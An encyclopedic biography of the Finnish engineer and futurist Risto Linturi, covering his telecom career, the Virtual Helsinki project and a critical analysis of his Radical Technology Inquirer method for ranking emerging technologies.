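# Risto Linturi: Finnish engineer, telecom research director and futurist

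## Career from early microcomputers to independent foresight

Risto Linturi (born 1957) is a Finnish engineer, entrepreneur and futurist. In the 1990s he was technology director of Helsinki Telephone, where he led the company's plan for a three-dimensional online copy of Helsinki. He later turned to forecasting as an independent consultant. Since 2012 he has been the chief developer of the Radical Technology Inquirer, a method for ranking emerging technologies by how much they could change society. The Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future uses the method, and this parliamentary interest gives his forecasts more weight than a consultant's usually carry. He has made forecasts in public since the 1990s, so some can now be checked against what happened.

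### Calculators, kits and manuals

Linturi wrote his first program in 1975, as he recalled in *Tekoälyn ja tietotyön tulevaisuus* (2025), a speech on the future of AI and knowledge work. He thinks it was Lunar Lander, a small game about landing on the Moon. Programmable calculators had just reached the market, but serious software ran on mainframes. A systems designer worked out what information an organisation needed and drew the flowcharts. A coder translated them into a language such as Cobol or Fortran and punched the code onto cards, and operators decided whose cards the machine would read next. As a student, Linturi punched only one program this way before teletype terminals let programmers type to the computer directly.

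He also built his first computers in the 1970s, according to his biography in *Speakers Bios & Abstracts* from the Drucker Forum, a management conference. The biography does not name the machines, but a home-built computer in Finland at that time was usually a kit. The historian Petri Saarikoski explains in *Club Activity in the Early Phases of Microcomputing in Finland* that high customs duties helped keep several well-known foreign models out of the country, and that some microprocessor importers offered only bare "evaluation kits" with a hexadecimal keyboard and a small LED display. Buyers of the Telmac 1800, a Finnish kit released in October 1977, were pleased if they managed to turn it on, but it sold about 2,000 units in four years, making it the country's most popular microcomputer.

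For part of this story, Saarikoski draws on a 1993 history of the microcomputer in Finland that Linturi edited with Martti Tala. But he also cites one of its chapters as an example of memoirs that play up hobbyists as the pioneers of personal computing.

Linturi holds an M.Sc. (Tech.), the Finnish master's degree in engineering. Innofactor, a software company on whose board he sat, outlines most of his career in *Candidates for the Board of Directors* (2024) but gives neither the university nor the year of the degree. His earliest dated technical work is Aspelund and Linturi's *Utilizing Petri Net Models for Multiprocessor Synchronization and Scheduling* (1981), which IBM issued as a research report in January of that year. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places, and a step can happen only when every place that feeds it holds a token. An engineer can draw two processors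 that need the same memory as two steps competing for a single token, then check whether they could block each other permanently.

After that his writing became more practical. The National Library of Finland's catalogue page *Linturi, Risto* lists him as a contributor to a user's guide to MS-DOS and PC-DOS (the text-based operating systems of the first IBM-compatible computers), a second MS-DOS book for demanding data processing, a book on early PC networking, a 1986 volume on business microcomputers and a later one on Windows 3.1. It lists him as an author of only one title from this group, a study of which personal computer features suited which groups of buyers.

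The manuals suited his business, which was IT training. The company he founded carried his own name and now trades as Tieturi, according to Innofactor's *Hallitukseen ehdolla olevat henkilöt* (2018), an earlier Finnish list of board candidates. In the 1990s he was teaching programmers to build software in three separate layers: the screens people use, the business rules, and the stored data.

### Helsinki Telephone and the Finnet companies

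Unlike most of Europe, where a single state monopoly ran the telephone network, Finland had dozens of private local companies that ran telephones in their own districts. The state's Post and Telegraph office, later called Tele, held the monopoly on long-distance calls. The largest local company was the Helsinki Telephone Association, known by its Finnish initials HPY. It became a limited company by 1995 and took the name Elisa Communications in 2000.

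The state and the private companies disagreed over whether sending data counted as telegraphy, which only the state could sell. *Operaattorien palvelukehitys*, a history of the operators' services by Veli-Matti Mattila, a former chief executive of Elisa, describes how a 1987 law settled the matter by opening the market, ahead of the rest of Europe. The private companies had already founded Datatie together in 1985 to sell data connections nationwide. Radiolinja followed in mobile telephony, and its network carried the world's first GSM call in 1991. When local, long-distance and international calls opened to competition in 1994, the companies had a joint long-distance carrier ready, Kaukoverkko Ysi. It soon took half the traffic, and long-distance prices halved.

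The Finnet group consisted of local companies that kept their own territories and jointly funded national ventures none could have run alone. According to the Drucker Forum biography, the group had 27 member companies and Linturi was twice elected its chairman. His chairmanship is plausible, given his senior position at the largest member, but that biography is the only source for it. The alliance did not last. HPY, which became Elisa, absorbed Radiolinja and Datatie, and by the early 2000s it was competing with DNA, a mobile operator formed by the remaining Finnet companies.

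From the 1980s, a Finnish household with a modem could dial into a menu service, choose a bank or a mailbox from a list and use it over a packet-switched network. HPY launched its own e-mail service, ELISA, in 1986. The two big menu services peaked in 1997 at 350,000 users, 55 per cent of them households, and Mattila credits them with making online banking common before the internet arrived. Tele began selling internet access in the autumn of 1994, and HPY followed with Kolumbus in March 1995.

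Internet use then grew fast enough to strain a network designed for voice calls. In December 1998 it made up 29 per cent of the outgoing traffic on HPY's telephone network, up from 10 per cent a year earlier. An ordinary modem reached at most 56 kilobits per second, while ADSL, which sends data over the same copper wire as the telephone, offered up to two megabits. HPY's research centre had piloted video over ADSL lines in 1994–95, and ADSL went on commercial sale at the end of the decade.

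Sources differ on Linturi's title at Helsinki Telephone. Some call him research director, but technology director is the safer choice, because Richard Roth used it in *High Tech, Finnish Style* (1999), a CBS News report from when Linturi still held the job, and Innofactor uses it too. Neither source gives the years he held the post. The British journalist Vic Keegan, in *Another first for Finland* (1999), called him "the guru attached to Helsinki Telephone".

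### The networked home

Both reporters visited his house. Roth reported that the front door opened when Linturi dialled a number on his mobile phone. Keegan, who went in September 1999, wrote that if someone rang the bell while Linturi was away, the house connected the bell to his phone, so that even from Paris he could talk to the visitor and let them in. A control room held 300 microchips. Lights went on and off as people walked through, and the ventilation dropped to a minimum in empty rooms. Linturi expected the coming Bluetooth radio standard to let his music follow him from room to room.

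Linturi's house invited comparison with the $40-million house of Microsoft's Bill Gates, where guests carried electronic badges so that the building could track them. Linturi disliked the idea. His sensors registered that a room was occupied but not who was in it, and he told Keegan that his children could accept that much. Information about his own location stayed in his phone, which he could switch off. He called the phone "my ultimate remote controller" and said that no one thought of it as Big Brother.

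Linturi thought broadband mattered because it would let everyone transmit, and he considered video on demand unimportant. Students could follow a class from home when it rained, doctors in remote places could consult specialists by video, and people working at home could see their colleagues. He expected phones to soon contain locating devices, so parents would know where their children were. Phones and e-mail would also weaken company hierarchies, he predicted, because anyone could reach the person who made the decisions, and bosses who wanted to stay important would need to keep their phones on.

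Much of this came about. Video calls for work, teaching and medicine are now ordinary, as are doorbells that ring on a phone and maps that show parents where their child is. Linturi was wrong about video on demand, which became one of the heaviest uses of home broadband. The first mass broadband also suited receiving video better than sending it, because ADSL carried data to the household much faster than away from it. He was most wrong about control. A phone's owner can still turn it off, but app makers and network operators routinely collect the location data that he thought would stay with the owner.

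Linturi's Drucker Forum biography says his ideas have influenced home banking, smart homes, digital cities and broadband architectures around the world. The smart home claim has the best outside support. Two foreign reporters saw the house working in 1999, and it got a lot of publicity, but neither reporter traces a later product to it. HPY ran early broadband trials, so Linturi, as its technology director, probably played some part in them. The evidence for his influence on network design abroad, and for a *Financial Times* nomination for the most innovative broadband strategy, comes from the biography. The home banking claim is the weakest. Mattila attributes the spread of home banking to the menu services run by HPY, the other phone companies and Tele, which were in use from the 1980s, when Linturi's documented work was in manuals and training.

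### Consultant, board member, forecaster

Linturi was already writing forecasts while he worked for the telephone company. The National Library of Finland lists him as the author of a set of scenarios for the information society of 2005 and as a contributor to *Sata ilmiötä 2000–2020* ("100 Phenomena"), a 1998 collection whose subtitle translates as "virtual Helsinki and the cyber mole". The reports he later wrote for Parliament used the same format of a hundred numbered items over a twenty-year horizon.

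One of Linturi's own ventures at the turn of the millennium was Gurusoft, an artificial intelligence company. In 2025 he said it had failed because it did not win customers, but he did not say whether the product worked. He described the failure as part of the dot-com crash, which began in March 2000.

Linturi joined the board of Innofactor, a Finnish software company built around Microsoft's products, in 2000, the year Sami Ensio founded it and became its chief executive. He stayed until 2010 and returned to the board of the listed parent company in 2018. By October 2024, companies he controlled held 826,411 shares, about 2.3 per cent of the total, and he had accepted a takeover offer for them. Innofactor classed him as independent of the company and of its main shareholders.

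From 2004 to 2014 he was also programme director of Radical Innovations at Aalto University. Aalto was formed in 2010 by merging three Helsinki universities, so the programme must have started at one of those.

Linturi's family business, R. Linturi Oyj, owned part of a second company, Sovelto, which sells training and consulting. He chaired Sovelto's board in 2018, and Innofactor's *Candidates for the Board of Directors* (2021) still listed him as chair. The 2024 edition no longer mentions Sovelto and describes him as an independent consultant working through the family business.

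The Finnish Forest Association's *Revolution in materials use is at hand* reports a talk Linturi gave during his Sovelto years to the forest industry, which was then publishing a vision for 2025 and had high hopes of bioenergy. He said the industry's annual production was worth about €20 billion, but would be worth half that if Finland burned all its forest growth for energy, and about €15 billion if it made only pulp. He added that within a couple of years solar panels would collect the same energy from a hundredth of the land. He therefore wanted the country to use each tree in stages, first as a place for recreation, then as timber, then for its fibres and molecules, and to burn only what was left. He also described robots that would plant and prune tree by tree, and beef fillet grown in pulp liquid, which he thought possible in theory. He gave no dates for these possibilities, but presented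 them with much the same assurance as his calculations.

According to his Drucker Forum biography, Linturi gave a keynote at the 2000 World Congress on Information Technology and held several international advisory roles. In 2007, according to the same biography, the Director-General of UNESCO invited him to join a "High-Level Group of Visionaries" on how people will acquire and share knowledge. The group's task was to produce a statement, the Kronberg Declaration. The biography is the only source for his part in the group, as it is for his Finnet chairmanship.

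### The Committee for the Future

The Finnish Parliament became Linturi's most important client. Its Committee for the Future has 17 members, drawn from the parties like those of any other committee. Parliament set it up temporarily in 1993, during a deep recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Unlike other committees, it seldom handles bills. Once in each electoral term the government gives Parliament a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee drafts Parliament's reply. It also advises other committees on long-range questions, follows research on forecasting methods and assesses how new technology may affect society. The Radical Technology Inquirer contributes to the last of these tasks.

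The committee commissions reports, hears experts and puts questions to the government, but it cannot give orders to ministries. Outsiders can help choose the questions. In May 2022 the committee was preparing a world meeting of similar committees from other parliaments, and Linturi suggested topics for the agenda in *Aihe-ehdotuksia kysymyksinä* (2022). One was how construction, industry and food production could become carbon neutral. He compared current climate policy to a man who tries to reach the far shore by lengthening his pier a little every year. This goes well in the shallows but gets harder as the water deepens, and the man needs a boat instead. Linturi proposed backcasting, in which planners start from the goal and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

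## Helsinki Arena 2000, the virtual city

Helsinki Arena 2000 was a consortium project that HPY led from early 1996. Its main goal was to give the people of Helsinki an affordable network for video, sound and data in 2000. Foreign reporters, however, came to see Virtual Helsinki, the project's three-dimensional copy of the city on the internet.

*Helsinki Arena 2000* (Linturi, Koivunen and Sulkanen, 2000) describes three parallel strands of work. In the first, the partners developed and tested services and their user interfaces, drawing on many Finnish and international multimedia research projects. In the second, they built the city model to give residents easy access to those services. The third extended HPY's multimedia network, which already worked in some parts of Helsinki, to other areas. Doing all three at once made sense because few people pay for a fast line until there are services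 to use on it, and companies rarely build video services for customers who cannot receive them. But a delay in any strand would hold back the others.

City officials worked with the telephone company on the model, according to Computing's *Helsinki, Finland*. Tiitola's (2002) city planning report on how the information society was changing Helsinki, *Tietoyhteiskunta Helsingin kaupunkirakenteen ja -kehityksen muokkaajana*, describes the partners as organisations interested in developing network applications.

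### Streets instead of menus

Virtual Helsinki would replace the menu lists of dial-up services with streets. The plan was to describe the city in VRML, according to *Visualizing real-time GPS data with Internet's VRML worlds*, a technical paper from the period. VRML, the Virtual Reality Modeling Language, was the usual format for three-dimensional scenes on the web. A VRML file lists shapes with their positions, colours and surface images, and software in the browser draws them from the user's position in the scene. The scene's creator can also attach a link to an object, so that clicking on a door, for example, opens a web page.

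Modelling the shapes of buildings took a lot of work. Before 2000, people in Helsinki did it by hand on expensive workstations, according to *Uuden sukupolven 3D-kaupunkimallit Helsinkiin!* (2016), a City of Helsinki brochure on the city's newer models. The brochure describes city modelling in those years as mostly the experiments of keen idealists.

Immo Tepperi, the architect of the virtual city, explained its use to Roth with the example of a pharmacy. In 1999, a resident who wanted to contact one had to find or guess its telephone number or web address. In the virtual city, the resident would open the model and move down the street to the pharmacy, where a link on the building would lead to its telephone or online service. The resident would have to remember only where the pharmacy was. The developers promised that this would be easier than operating a video recorder.

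In Keegan's description of the same design, a user could stop at a house to telephone its resident, or at a restaurant to order food. A telephone company was well placed to offer this because its directory already matched names and addresses to numbers. Buses and taxis would appear in the model at their real positions. Each vehicle would have to determine its position, for example by satellite, and send it to a server, which would move the matching shape in the scene.

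Most of this was still a plan in September 1999. The multimedia network was running in parts of the city, but the virtual streets, the calls from buildings and the live buses were not due until 2000. Keegan found one place where ordinary people could already transmit, a pinewood booth by the Lasipalatsi building in the city centre. It held a screen, a web camera and a microphone, and anyone could go in and address politicians or others watching online.

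### What the network had to carry

Most high-capacity networks of the time brought video from a service provider into the home. Linturi and colleagues, who ran the project, claimed that HPY's was the first commercial network that could carry video of guaranteed good quality between any two homes. Whether or not it was the first, the technical difference was real. On the ordinary internet, data waits in a queue whenever a link is busy, and the picture freezes until it arrives. A network that guarantees quality has to reserve enough capacity along the whole route, in both directions, throughout the call. In the 1990s, video of roughly videocassette quality took about 1.5 megabits per second, some 27 times what the fastest telephone modem could receive.

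A home on the multimedia network could also send video to thousands of other homes. No household line could carry thousands of copies of the same film, so the practical method is for the home to send one copy, which the network duplicates along the way.

The city model needed a fast line too. Ishida, a computer scientist who worked on a similar project in Kyoto, calls the virtual city the face of the Helsinki project in the short history *Digital City, Smart City and Beyond* (2017). As the model became more accurate, Ishida notes, viewing it took more computing power and bandwidth. The geographer Inkinen pointed out in *A city revised* (2001) that with VRML, the user's computer had to fetch the whole model before showing it. A ten-megabyte model, for example, would take about 24 minutes to download over a 56-kilobit modem and 40 seconds over a two-megabit line. The model therefore gave people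 a reason to buy broadband, but was hardly usable without it.

Virtual Turku, a similar project in south-west Finland, avoided part of this problem by sending only the district where the user was "standing". It covered about 50 hectares of the city centre. Even so, it required a 3D graphics card and a processor of at least 200 megahertz, when only 46 per cent of Finnish households had a computer. Inkinen concluded that few people could use the model in practice, although it was theoretically open to everyone.

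### Why a telephone company wanted residents to broadcast

Linturi's wish for everyone to be able to transmit served commercial as well as democratic aims. HPY wanted the project to speed up broadband adoption, and it favoured uses in which local people and businesses produced the content, because these could bring money to both the community and the local operator.

A network of 1,000 homes offers 1,000 possible connections if each home can only fetch films from one server, but 499,500 if any home can call any other. Most of those pairs will never speak, so the number overstates the network's value, but each new subscriber does make the line a little more useful to the existing ones. Ishida's example is a club of classic-car owners who help each other with repairs over live video. The members supply the content themselves, so the operator can sell the connections without paying a film studio.

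The same arithmetic works against a new network. Ten connected homes make only 45 pairs, and the classic-car owner probably knows nobody in those homes. HPY therefore needed to offer something worth having before the neighbours joined, and services in the virtual city could have met that need.

Shops were another possible source of income. Local telephone companies usually built Finland's three-dimensional cities, and Inkinen found that in Turku they hoped to earn money from online commerce. The development executive there wanted an exact copy of the city in which ordinary people could meet and shop. Inkinen wondered whether firms would one day pay extra for a place in the model that matched their real address. A company on a side street would have little reason to do so, since the model would reproduce its poor location.

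The city's own energy company had a simpler business in Arabianranta, a new district also known as Helsinki Virtual Village. According to Tiitola, it was laying optical fibre during construction and leasing it to any operator that wanted it, at prices meant to be affordable for small firms. Planners expected the district to have about 7,000 residents and 5,000 jobs. The energy company could earn rent whichever services residents liked, whereas HPY had based its network on a particular idea of how they would use it.

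### What residents got

The project's most concrete product on the web was Arenanet, a portal meant to give the Helsinki region easy access to digital services by the end of 2000. Tiitola, writing in March 2002, called it ambitious. Visitors could set up a video link between two computers, look up statistics, enter a virtual museum, and follow links to the city's own pages and to sites about its districts. Tiitola relies largely on Arenanet's description of itself, gives no visitor numbers, and does not mention calls placed by selecting a building or buses shown live.

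Residents had little use for the three-dimensional city. *The fourth dimension of the city or transforming urban images* (Inkinen, 2002) compared the online models of Helsinki, Tampere and Turku using interviews with experts. The models were hard to use and their purpose was unclear. A lot of excited press coverage had helped make them widely known, but few people used them often. Inkinen called the virtual city "a city with no inhabitants", made by computer professionals for other computer professionals.

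Ishida reaches the opposite conclusion, that Finns accepted the 3D Helsinki because they always prefer new technology. Inkinen is the more reliable source, having done the fieldwork at the time. Ishida was writing some 15 years later, in a brief overview that gives no usage figures and cites only the paper by Linturi and his colleagues for Helsinki. The 2002 conclusions cover three cities together, so they don't show whether Helsinki did better than the others, but the earlier Turku study, based on 73 in-depth interviews and 228 short street interviews, had similar findings. Local people knew about the models but had not used them, and those who had tried Virtual Turku found it no more than attractive and fun for a while.

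Slow computers and modems explain some of this, but not all. People were willing to join a digital city on 1990s equipment if it gave them someone to talk to. Ishida also describes Amsterdam's digital city, which began as a link between citizens and the municipal council and presented everything as text, with terminals in places such as libraries. It registered 10,000 people in its first ten weeks and had 80,000 users by 1998.

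Helsinki had its own modest version of this in Kotikatu ("home street"), a project that helped districts run their own websites. The federation of neighbourhood associations thought it up, public bodies paid for it, and Arenanet linked to it. The site for Maunula, a northern suburb, had events, notices, a housing exchange, a map and a discussion board, and Tiitola singled out its makers as very active. This was local content of the kind HPY had hoped for, but it needed neither a three-dimensional model nor guaranteed video. Maunula fits Tiitola's rule of thumb that technical projects work best when they suit groups that already exist.

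The services in the plan did eventually arrive, but on flat maps. People now tap a restaurant on their phone to call it or order a meal, and watch the bus or the courier approach. They usually start by typing a name into a search box. Tepperi had compared the virtual walk with guessing a web address, and the walk seemed better. Once good search engines made guessing unnecessary, the walk was just a slower alternative to searching.

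### Linturi's verdict and the broadband that followed

In his September 2025 speech, Linturi listed Virtual Helsinki among his projects from the time of the dot-com crash and joked that it had a brilliant future behind it. He added that the broadband networks were still built, and that the internet went from a promise to an everyday tool for work.

He is right about the networks. In April 2000, Elisa Communications and Nokia (2000) announced that Elisa, formerly HPY, would sell always-on, high-speed DSL to homes in greater Helsinki, with a Nokia device for wireless access throughout the house. This was close to the original deadline. But because ADSL uploads were slow, it did not make every household an equal broadcaster.

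It is hard to say how much Helsinki Arena 2000 contributed to the arrival of broadband in Helsinki. HPY had tested video over ADSL before the project began, it faced competitors, and cities without a virtual copy got broadband at about the same time. The project may well have sped up the work by giving engineers a demanding goal and the public something to look at, but there is no good reason to think that Helsinki would have gone without broadband otherwise.

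Linturi still sees value in the three-dimensional interface. In the same speech he pointed to BMW's car factories, which have working digital copies with live sensor data, and said that Finland had been ahead in 2000 and then stopped. As evidence he cited the Metaverse Standards Forum, where more than 2,600 organisations work on moving 3D models between platforms and few members are Finnish. A factory copy also avoids the main weakness that Inkinen found in the virtual cities, because its users know what they need it for, such as finding an overheating part or testing a change before making it.

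Helsinki's own later models partly answer his complaint. In December 2016 the City of Helsinki released two models of the whole city as open data. One is a mesh of triangles that software computed from aerial photographs, accurate enough to show trees and parked cars. The other is a database that labels the parts of buildings, such as roofs and windows, so a planner can count the windows with a sea view. Officials now use the models for energy planning, climate work and building permits, as a specialist on the city's team explains in Mayors of Europe's *How Helsinki Reads Its Own City*. These uses are mostly professional, whereas Virtual Helsinki was meant to connect the public with shops and neighbours. The newer models do not seem to be based on it. The city's brochure traces them to a planning competition of the 1980s and a 1999 model of the Töölönlahti bay area, and the trade site US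 Construction Zone credits the first comprehensive model, in 2001, to Kari Kaisla, a city specialist. Neither the brochure nor Kaisla's timeline in *Helsingin kaupunkimallit ja niiden hyödyntäminen* (2024) mentions Helsinki Arena 2000. City officials had worked with HPY, so some data or experience may have passed between the two efforts, but none of these accounts shows that it did.

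## The Radical Technology Inquirer and how it ranks technologies

In 2012 the Committee for the Future commissioned Linturi and Osmo Kuusi, a futures researcher who had worked for the committee since 1999, to compare all the new technologies that might change society over the next couple of decades. The idea came from Ville Vähämäki, a member of Parliament who chaired the committee's section on radical technologies. He complained that lists of promising technologies were common but hardly anyone could explain why one technology ranked above another.

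Kuusi began with a preliminary study, *Tulevaisuuden radikaalit teknologiset ratkaisut* (Kuusi, 2013), and the first full report came out in September 2013. Toni Ahlqvist of VTT, the state technical research centre, was its third author. The English edition, *100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist, 2015), says that the first ranking also took account of Finland's skills and its access to export markets. It calls the scores for social impact "ad hoc judgments of four evaluators".

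Linturi checked the forecasts in 2016, and he and Kuusi published a second full version in 2018. *Radical Technology Inquirer*, a page from EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessors, lists the later applications. In 2020 Linturi used the method to examine which technologies helped against COVID-19 and how the pandemic was affecting the changes he had forecast. *Kohti parempaa tulevaisuutta!* (Linturi, 2020), which appeared in English in 2021, applied the method to sustainable development. In it, Linturi imagined each forecast change as already complete and well regulated, then compared it with the United Nations' development goals. The committee's studies of 2025 and 2026 added AI to the method.

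*Radical Technology Inquirer* (Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues, 2022), a peer-reviewed paper, gives the fullest account of the 2018 version. Its authors include Vähämäki and Maria Höyssä, the committee's senior adviser, so the people who ordered and used the method helped write its main defence. According to the paper, the committee commented on the basic design but did not influence the data or the analysis.

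### From news links to a hundred technologies

The Radical Technology Inquirer's raw material is news, gathered through a Facebook group that started in March 2013 with Linturi and the committee's permanent expert, Olli Hietanen, as moderators. Members write in Finnish. Each new thread must begin with a link to a breakthrough or major advance, which other members discuss, adding links of their own. By the time of the 2018 report, the group had up to 2,600 members and produced 40 to 60 threads a month. The authors picked 1,600 links, which 213 people had suggested. Only 26 of them were women and nearly all were Finns, but the links led to about 400 sources around the world, almost all in English.

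Many of these sources were popular science and technology sites. Linturi and colleagues often preferred them to the original research papers because they were easier to find and read, and checked the facts "when necessary". They argue that a steady stream of news catches breakthroughs that no panel would think to look for. News is less reliable for spotting slow change. In *Technological change 2013–2016* (Linturi, 2016), the follow-up to the first report, Linturi found advances that the group had missed. He also noted that a service that grows by gaining users makes the news only once it is already important. A fashionable technology can also collect many links without being any closer to use.

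The authors sorted the links into 100 anticipated radical technologies, or ARTs. Each ART covers all the technical solutions that would remove the same bottleneck. Solar panels and fuel cells both produce electricity, for example, but they are separate ARTs because different problems hold them back. The authors chose 100 because it is easy to communicate, and they redraw the categories as the problems change. "Big data" was a single ART in 2013. By 2018 the difficulty had moved from collecting data to processing it, so they split the category into several.

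Each ART then gets a maturity level from 1 to 7. At level 1, researchers have shown in theory that the idea can work, and at level 2, laboratory tests confirm it. At level 3, a laboratory prototype exists, though cost or durability may still be a problem. Level 4 requires a working prototype that would be viable to produce. At level 5, well-funded companies are competing to finish a production model, or one is nearly ready. At level 6, customers are receiving products in growing numbers, and at level 7, competing products are meeting rising demand.

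Each technology has a single level for all its uses, which the authors list as a limitation of the method. Their example is augmented reality glasses, which were close to ready for maintenance work but too bulky and expensive for entertainment. They kept the single level because they lacked the resources for more, and because money spent on one use generally helps develop the others.

### Twenty needs and two ways of meeting each

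To judge what a technology might change, the authors divided organised life into 20 global value-producing networks (GVNs), each serving one basic need. Linturi started from an intuitive list and compared it with industrial classifications and directories like the Yellow Pages. He assigned every type of organisation to the need it mainly served, placing churches, for example, under existential meaning. When a type of organisation didn't fit any network, he added a new one, and he stopped when every type had a place.

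Each network has a dominant regime, which is the present way of meeting the need, and a challenger regime, which new technology could make possible by 2037. In passenger transport, the dominant regime is private cars with drivers plus public transport, and the challenger is driverless transport sold as a service. In health care, people now rely on the health service and general advice, and under the challenger regime they would diagnose themselves more and follow individual diets. The authors took the idea of regimes from Frank Geels, who studies how technologies replace one another. His regimes include the habits, rules and infrastructure that grow up around a technology, so a better product may take decades to displace an older one.

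The choice of challenger affects the ranking, because the highest scores go to technologies that make the challenger possible. For food, the expert workshops found more than one credible future. Food production could move into cities, with robots preparing meals locally, or robots could take over farming in the countryside. The authors chose the local version because it differed more from the present. That difference makes the change easier to see but does not make that version more likely.

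### Two thousand scores

With 100 technologies and 20 networks there are 2,000 pairs to assess. For each pair the authors wrote a short statement of what the mature technology might do. Under speech recognition and logistics, for example, they wrote that a delivery robot could talk to customers and act as a shop. Linturi and Kuusi then gave each pair a score, using these criteria for the average effect per person in the developed world:

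| Score | Expected effect of the mature technology |
|---|---|
| 0 | No tangible evidence of an effect |
| 1 | Enough benefit to make the technology worth using |
| 3 | €2–20 a year, or 1–10 hours a year |
| 5 | €20–200 a year, or 10–100 hours a year |
| 10 | One possible way to bring about the challenger regime, and either more than €200 a year or a weekly effect on at least one person in ten |
| 20 | Same size of effect as for 10, but the challenger regime cannot do without the technology |

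The scorers estimate a technology's effect in both money and time and use whichever is larger. For robotic legs that let a disabled person climb stairs, they can estimate how many people would use them in 2037 and for how long. The score measures the size of a change, whether or not it is welcome. Ray guns, for example, got a point in logistics because they could disrupt traffic.

Linturi and Kuusi set all 2,000 scores. In 2016, Linturi had written that the rating depended too much on how well the evaluator understood and remembered each technology. The Facebook group and 88 invited experts reviewed the work for the 2018 version, but Linturi and Kuusi made the final decisions. The experts met in 12 workshops, two on the overall structure and ten on the individual networks. Those ten workshops had an average of 200 scores each to cover, which left little time for any one score.

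Linturi and colleagues reply that a 5 has to mean the same in health care as in logistics. Nobody is an expert in every field, so separate expert panels would each need an unrealistic amount of time to learn about the others. They thought it more practical for two people to balance the scores roughly after listening to the specialists. This is a reasonable argument for having the same people score everything, but it doesn't show that another pair would have reached similar scores, and the paper gives no figures on how often Linturi and Kuusi agreed. An outsider could try to repeat the scoring, because the 2018 report publishes the source links and the criteria.

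### What the formula does

The ranking comes from a simple formula:

**total value = maturity × sum of the 20 impact scores**

Neural networks and deep learning came first in 2018. They scored 20 in four networks: automation of work, work and income, acquiring information, and power structures. The other 16 scores brought the sum to 191, and at maturity level 5 the total was 5 × 191 = 955. Autonomous cars and trucks were also at level 5 but had a sum of 134, which gave 5 × 134 = 670. The full top ten was:

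| Technology | Maturity | Sum of impacts | Total value | Place by impacts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and deep learning | 5 | 191 | 955 | 1 |
| Autonomous cars and trucks | 5 | 134 | 670 | 3 |
| Environment scanning and positioning | 7 | 93 | 651 | 6= |
| AI performing local work on a global basis | 4 | 159 | 636 | 2 |
| DNA reading and writing | 7 | 90 | 630 | 8= |
| Rapid development of photovoltaics | 7 | 84 | 588 | 10 |
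| Commercial platforms for the sharing economy | 6 | 97 | 582 | 5 |
| Speech recognition, synthesis and interpreting | 6 | 93 | 558 | 6= |
| Real-time 3D modelling of the environment | 6 | 90 | 540 | 8= |
| Material scanner (hyperspectral camera) | 5 | 103 | 515 | 4 |

The last column ranks only these ten technologies. The hyperspectral camera, which identifies materials by the wavelengths of light they reflect, is fourth by impact but drops to tenth after multiplication. Solar panels rise from tenth to sixth.

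Giving more weight to technologies that are nearly ready makes sense, because they are more likely to have an effect within 20 years. But the levels only put stages in order. The formula gives a technology at level 6 twice the total it would have at level 3, although nothing shows that it is twice as likely to succeed. Small differences of judgement can therefore have a large effect on the ranking. If the scorers had put AI performing local work at level 5 instead of 4, its total would have been 795 and it would have come second.

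In one of the paper's own examples, maturity levels account for most of the gap between two scores. Cloud computing got 399 points and the prevention of dementia 132, which the authors attribute to cloud computing's many uses. But the sums were 57 and 44 before they were multiplied by the maturity levels, 7 for cloud computing and 3 for dementia prevention.

Adding up the scores favors technologies with many uses. The authors intended this because they think investment depends on how many markets a technology could serve, not just on the size of the main one. Seven scores of 3 total 21 points and so rank above a single score of 20, even though the seven effects together are worth between €14 and €140 per person a year and the single one may be worth more than €200.

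The authors also point to the internet of 1993. Nobody could have called it critical to any of the 20 needs then, but it would have scored between 1 and 5 points in most networks, and the authors think its overall score would have been high. This is a good argument for adding up the scores, but it fits badly with multiplying by maturity. Five points in every network would make 100, enough for fifth place by impact among the 2018 top ten. But the authors say that internet applications were immature in 1993. At maturity level 3 the total would have been 300, and even at level 5 it would have been 500, less than the hyperspectral camera got. Other technologies of 1993 might have scored lower still, so the internet could have ranked well in its own year, but the example doesn't show that it would have.

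The top ten also counts some expectations more than once. Driverless vehicles need environment scanning and real-time 3D modelling, and each of the three ARTs gets 40 points from passenger transport and logistics. If driverless transport took much longer than expected, all three would be ranked too high.

All 20 networks count equally. Linturi explained in 2016 that the team had split the largest areas of life so that it would not need weights, and he suggested asking a panel of experts to test this. The 2018 formula still has no weights. The authors warn that individual scores may be inaccurate and that the order is only indicative, so a gap such as that between 588 and 582 is not meaningful. The list is more useful for separating the top group from the bottom than for determining which technology ranks sixth.

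### How the 2013 forecasts did

The best evidence for the method is Linturi's follow-up, in which he divided the 100 technologies from 2013 into four groups by rank and compared how far each group had advanced by early 2016. The average rate of progress was 3.64 for the top 25, 3.36 for the next 25, 3.00 for the third group and 2.76 for the last. Eighteen of the top 25 had advanced significantly, including DNA sequencing, 3D printing and solar energy.

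The order is what the method's developers would hope for, but the test was weak. One of the forecasters ran it, and the grades came from expert assessment of the news material rather than a fixed measure such as sales. A technology that attracted attention in 2013 could get a high score then and a lot of news afterwards. The 2013 ranking also included maturity and research activity, so it favoured technologies that were already moving fast. Linturi acknowledged this and said the result was partly to be expected, though not trivial. A comparison with a plain list of the best-funded technologies would have shown whether the 20 networks added anything.

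The follow-up also measured technical and commercial progress over less than three years, whereas the method is meant to anticipate changes in society over decades. Some of its judgements were too optimistic. In 2016 Linturi judged that augmented reality glasses were close to a very broad market breakthrough, but in 2022 he and his colleagues still described them as expensive, bulky and short of applications.

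The 2022 paper also compares the networks in 2013 and 2018. The total value of the technologies affecting passenger transport grew almost fivefold, the most of any network. For education and for help with disabilities, it grew by about a quarter or less. The paper attributes this to entrenched institutions in education and a lack of investment in technology for disabled people. But the scoring changed completely between the two reports, and a seven-level maturity scale replaced the earlier four-level one. The order of the networks is therefore more informative than the size of the growth, and a slow-growing network may have started with high scores.

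### The European version

In 2016 the European Commission invited tenders for a Europe-wide version of the tool, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' seminar page *The Radical Innovation Breakthrough Inquirer*. The Finland Futures Research Centre led the project, known as RIBRI, with partners in Germany and Romania. Work began in the summer of 2017, too early to use the 2018 version, so the team started from the 2013 one. It kept the hundred breakthroughs and the twenty networks but changed how it found and judged them. Kuusi co-wrote the final report, *100 Radical Innovation Breakthroughs for the future* (Warnke, Cuhls and colleagues, 2019), but Linturi did not.

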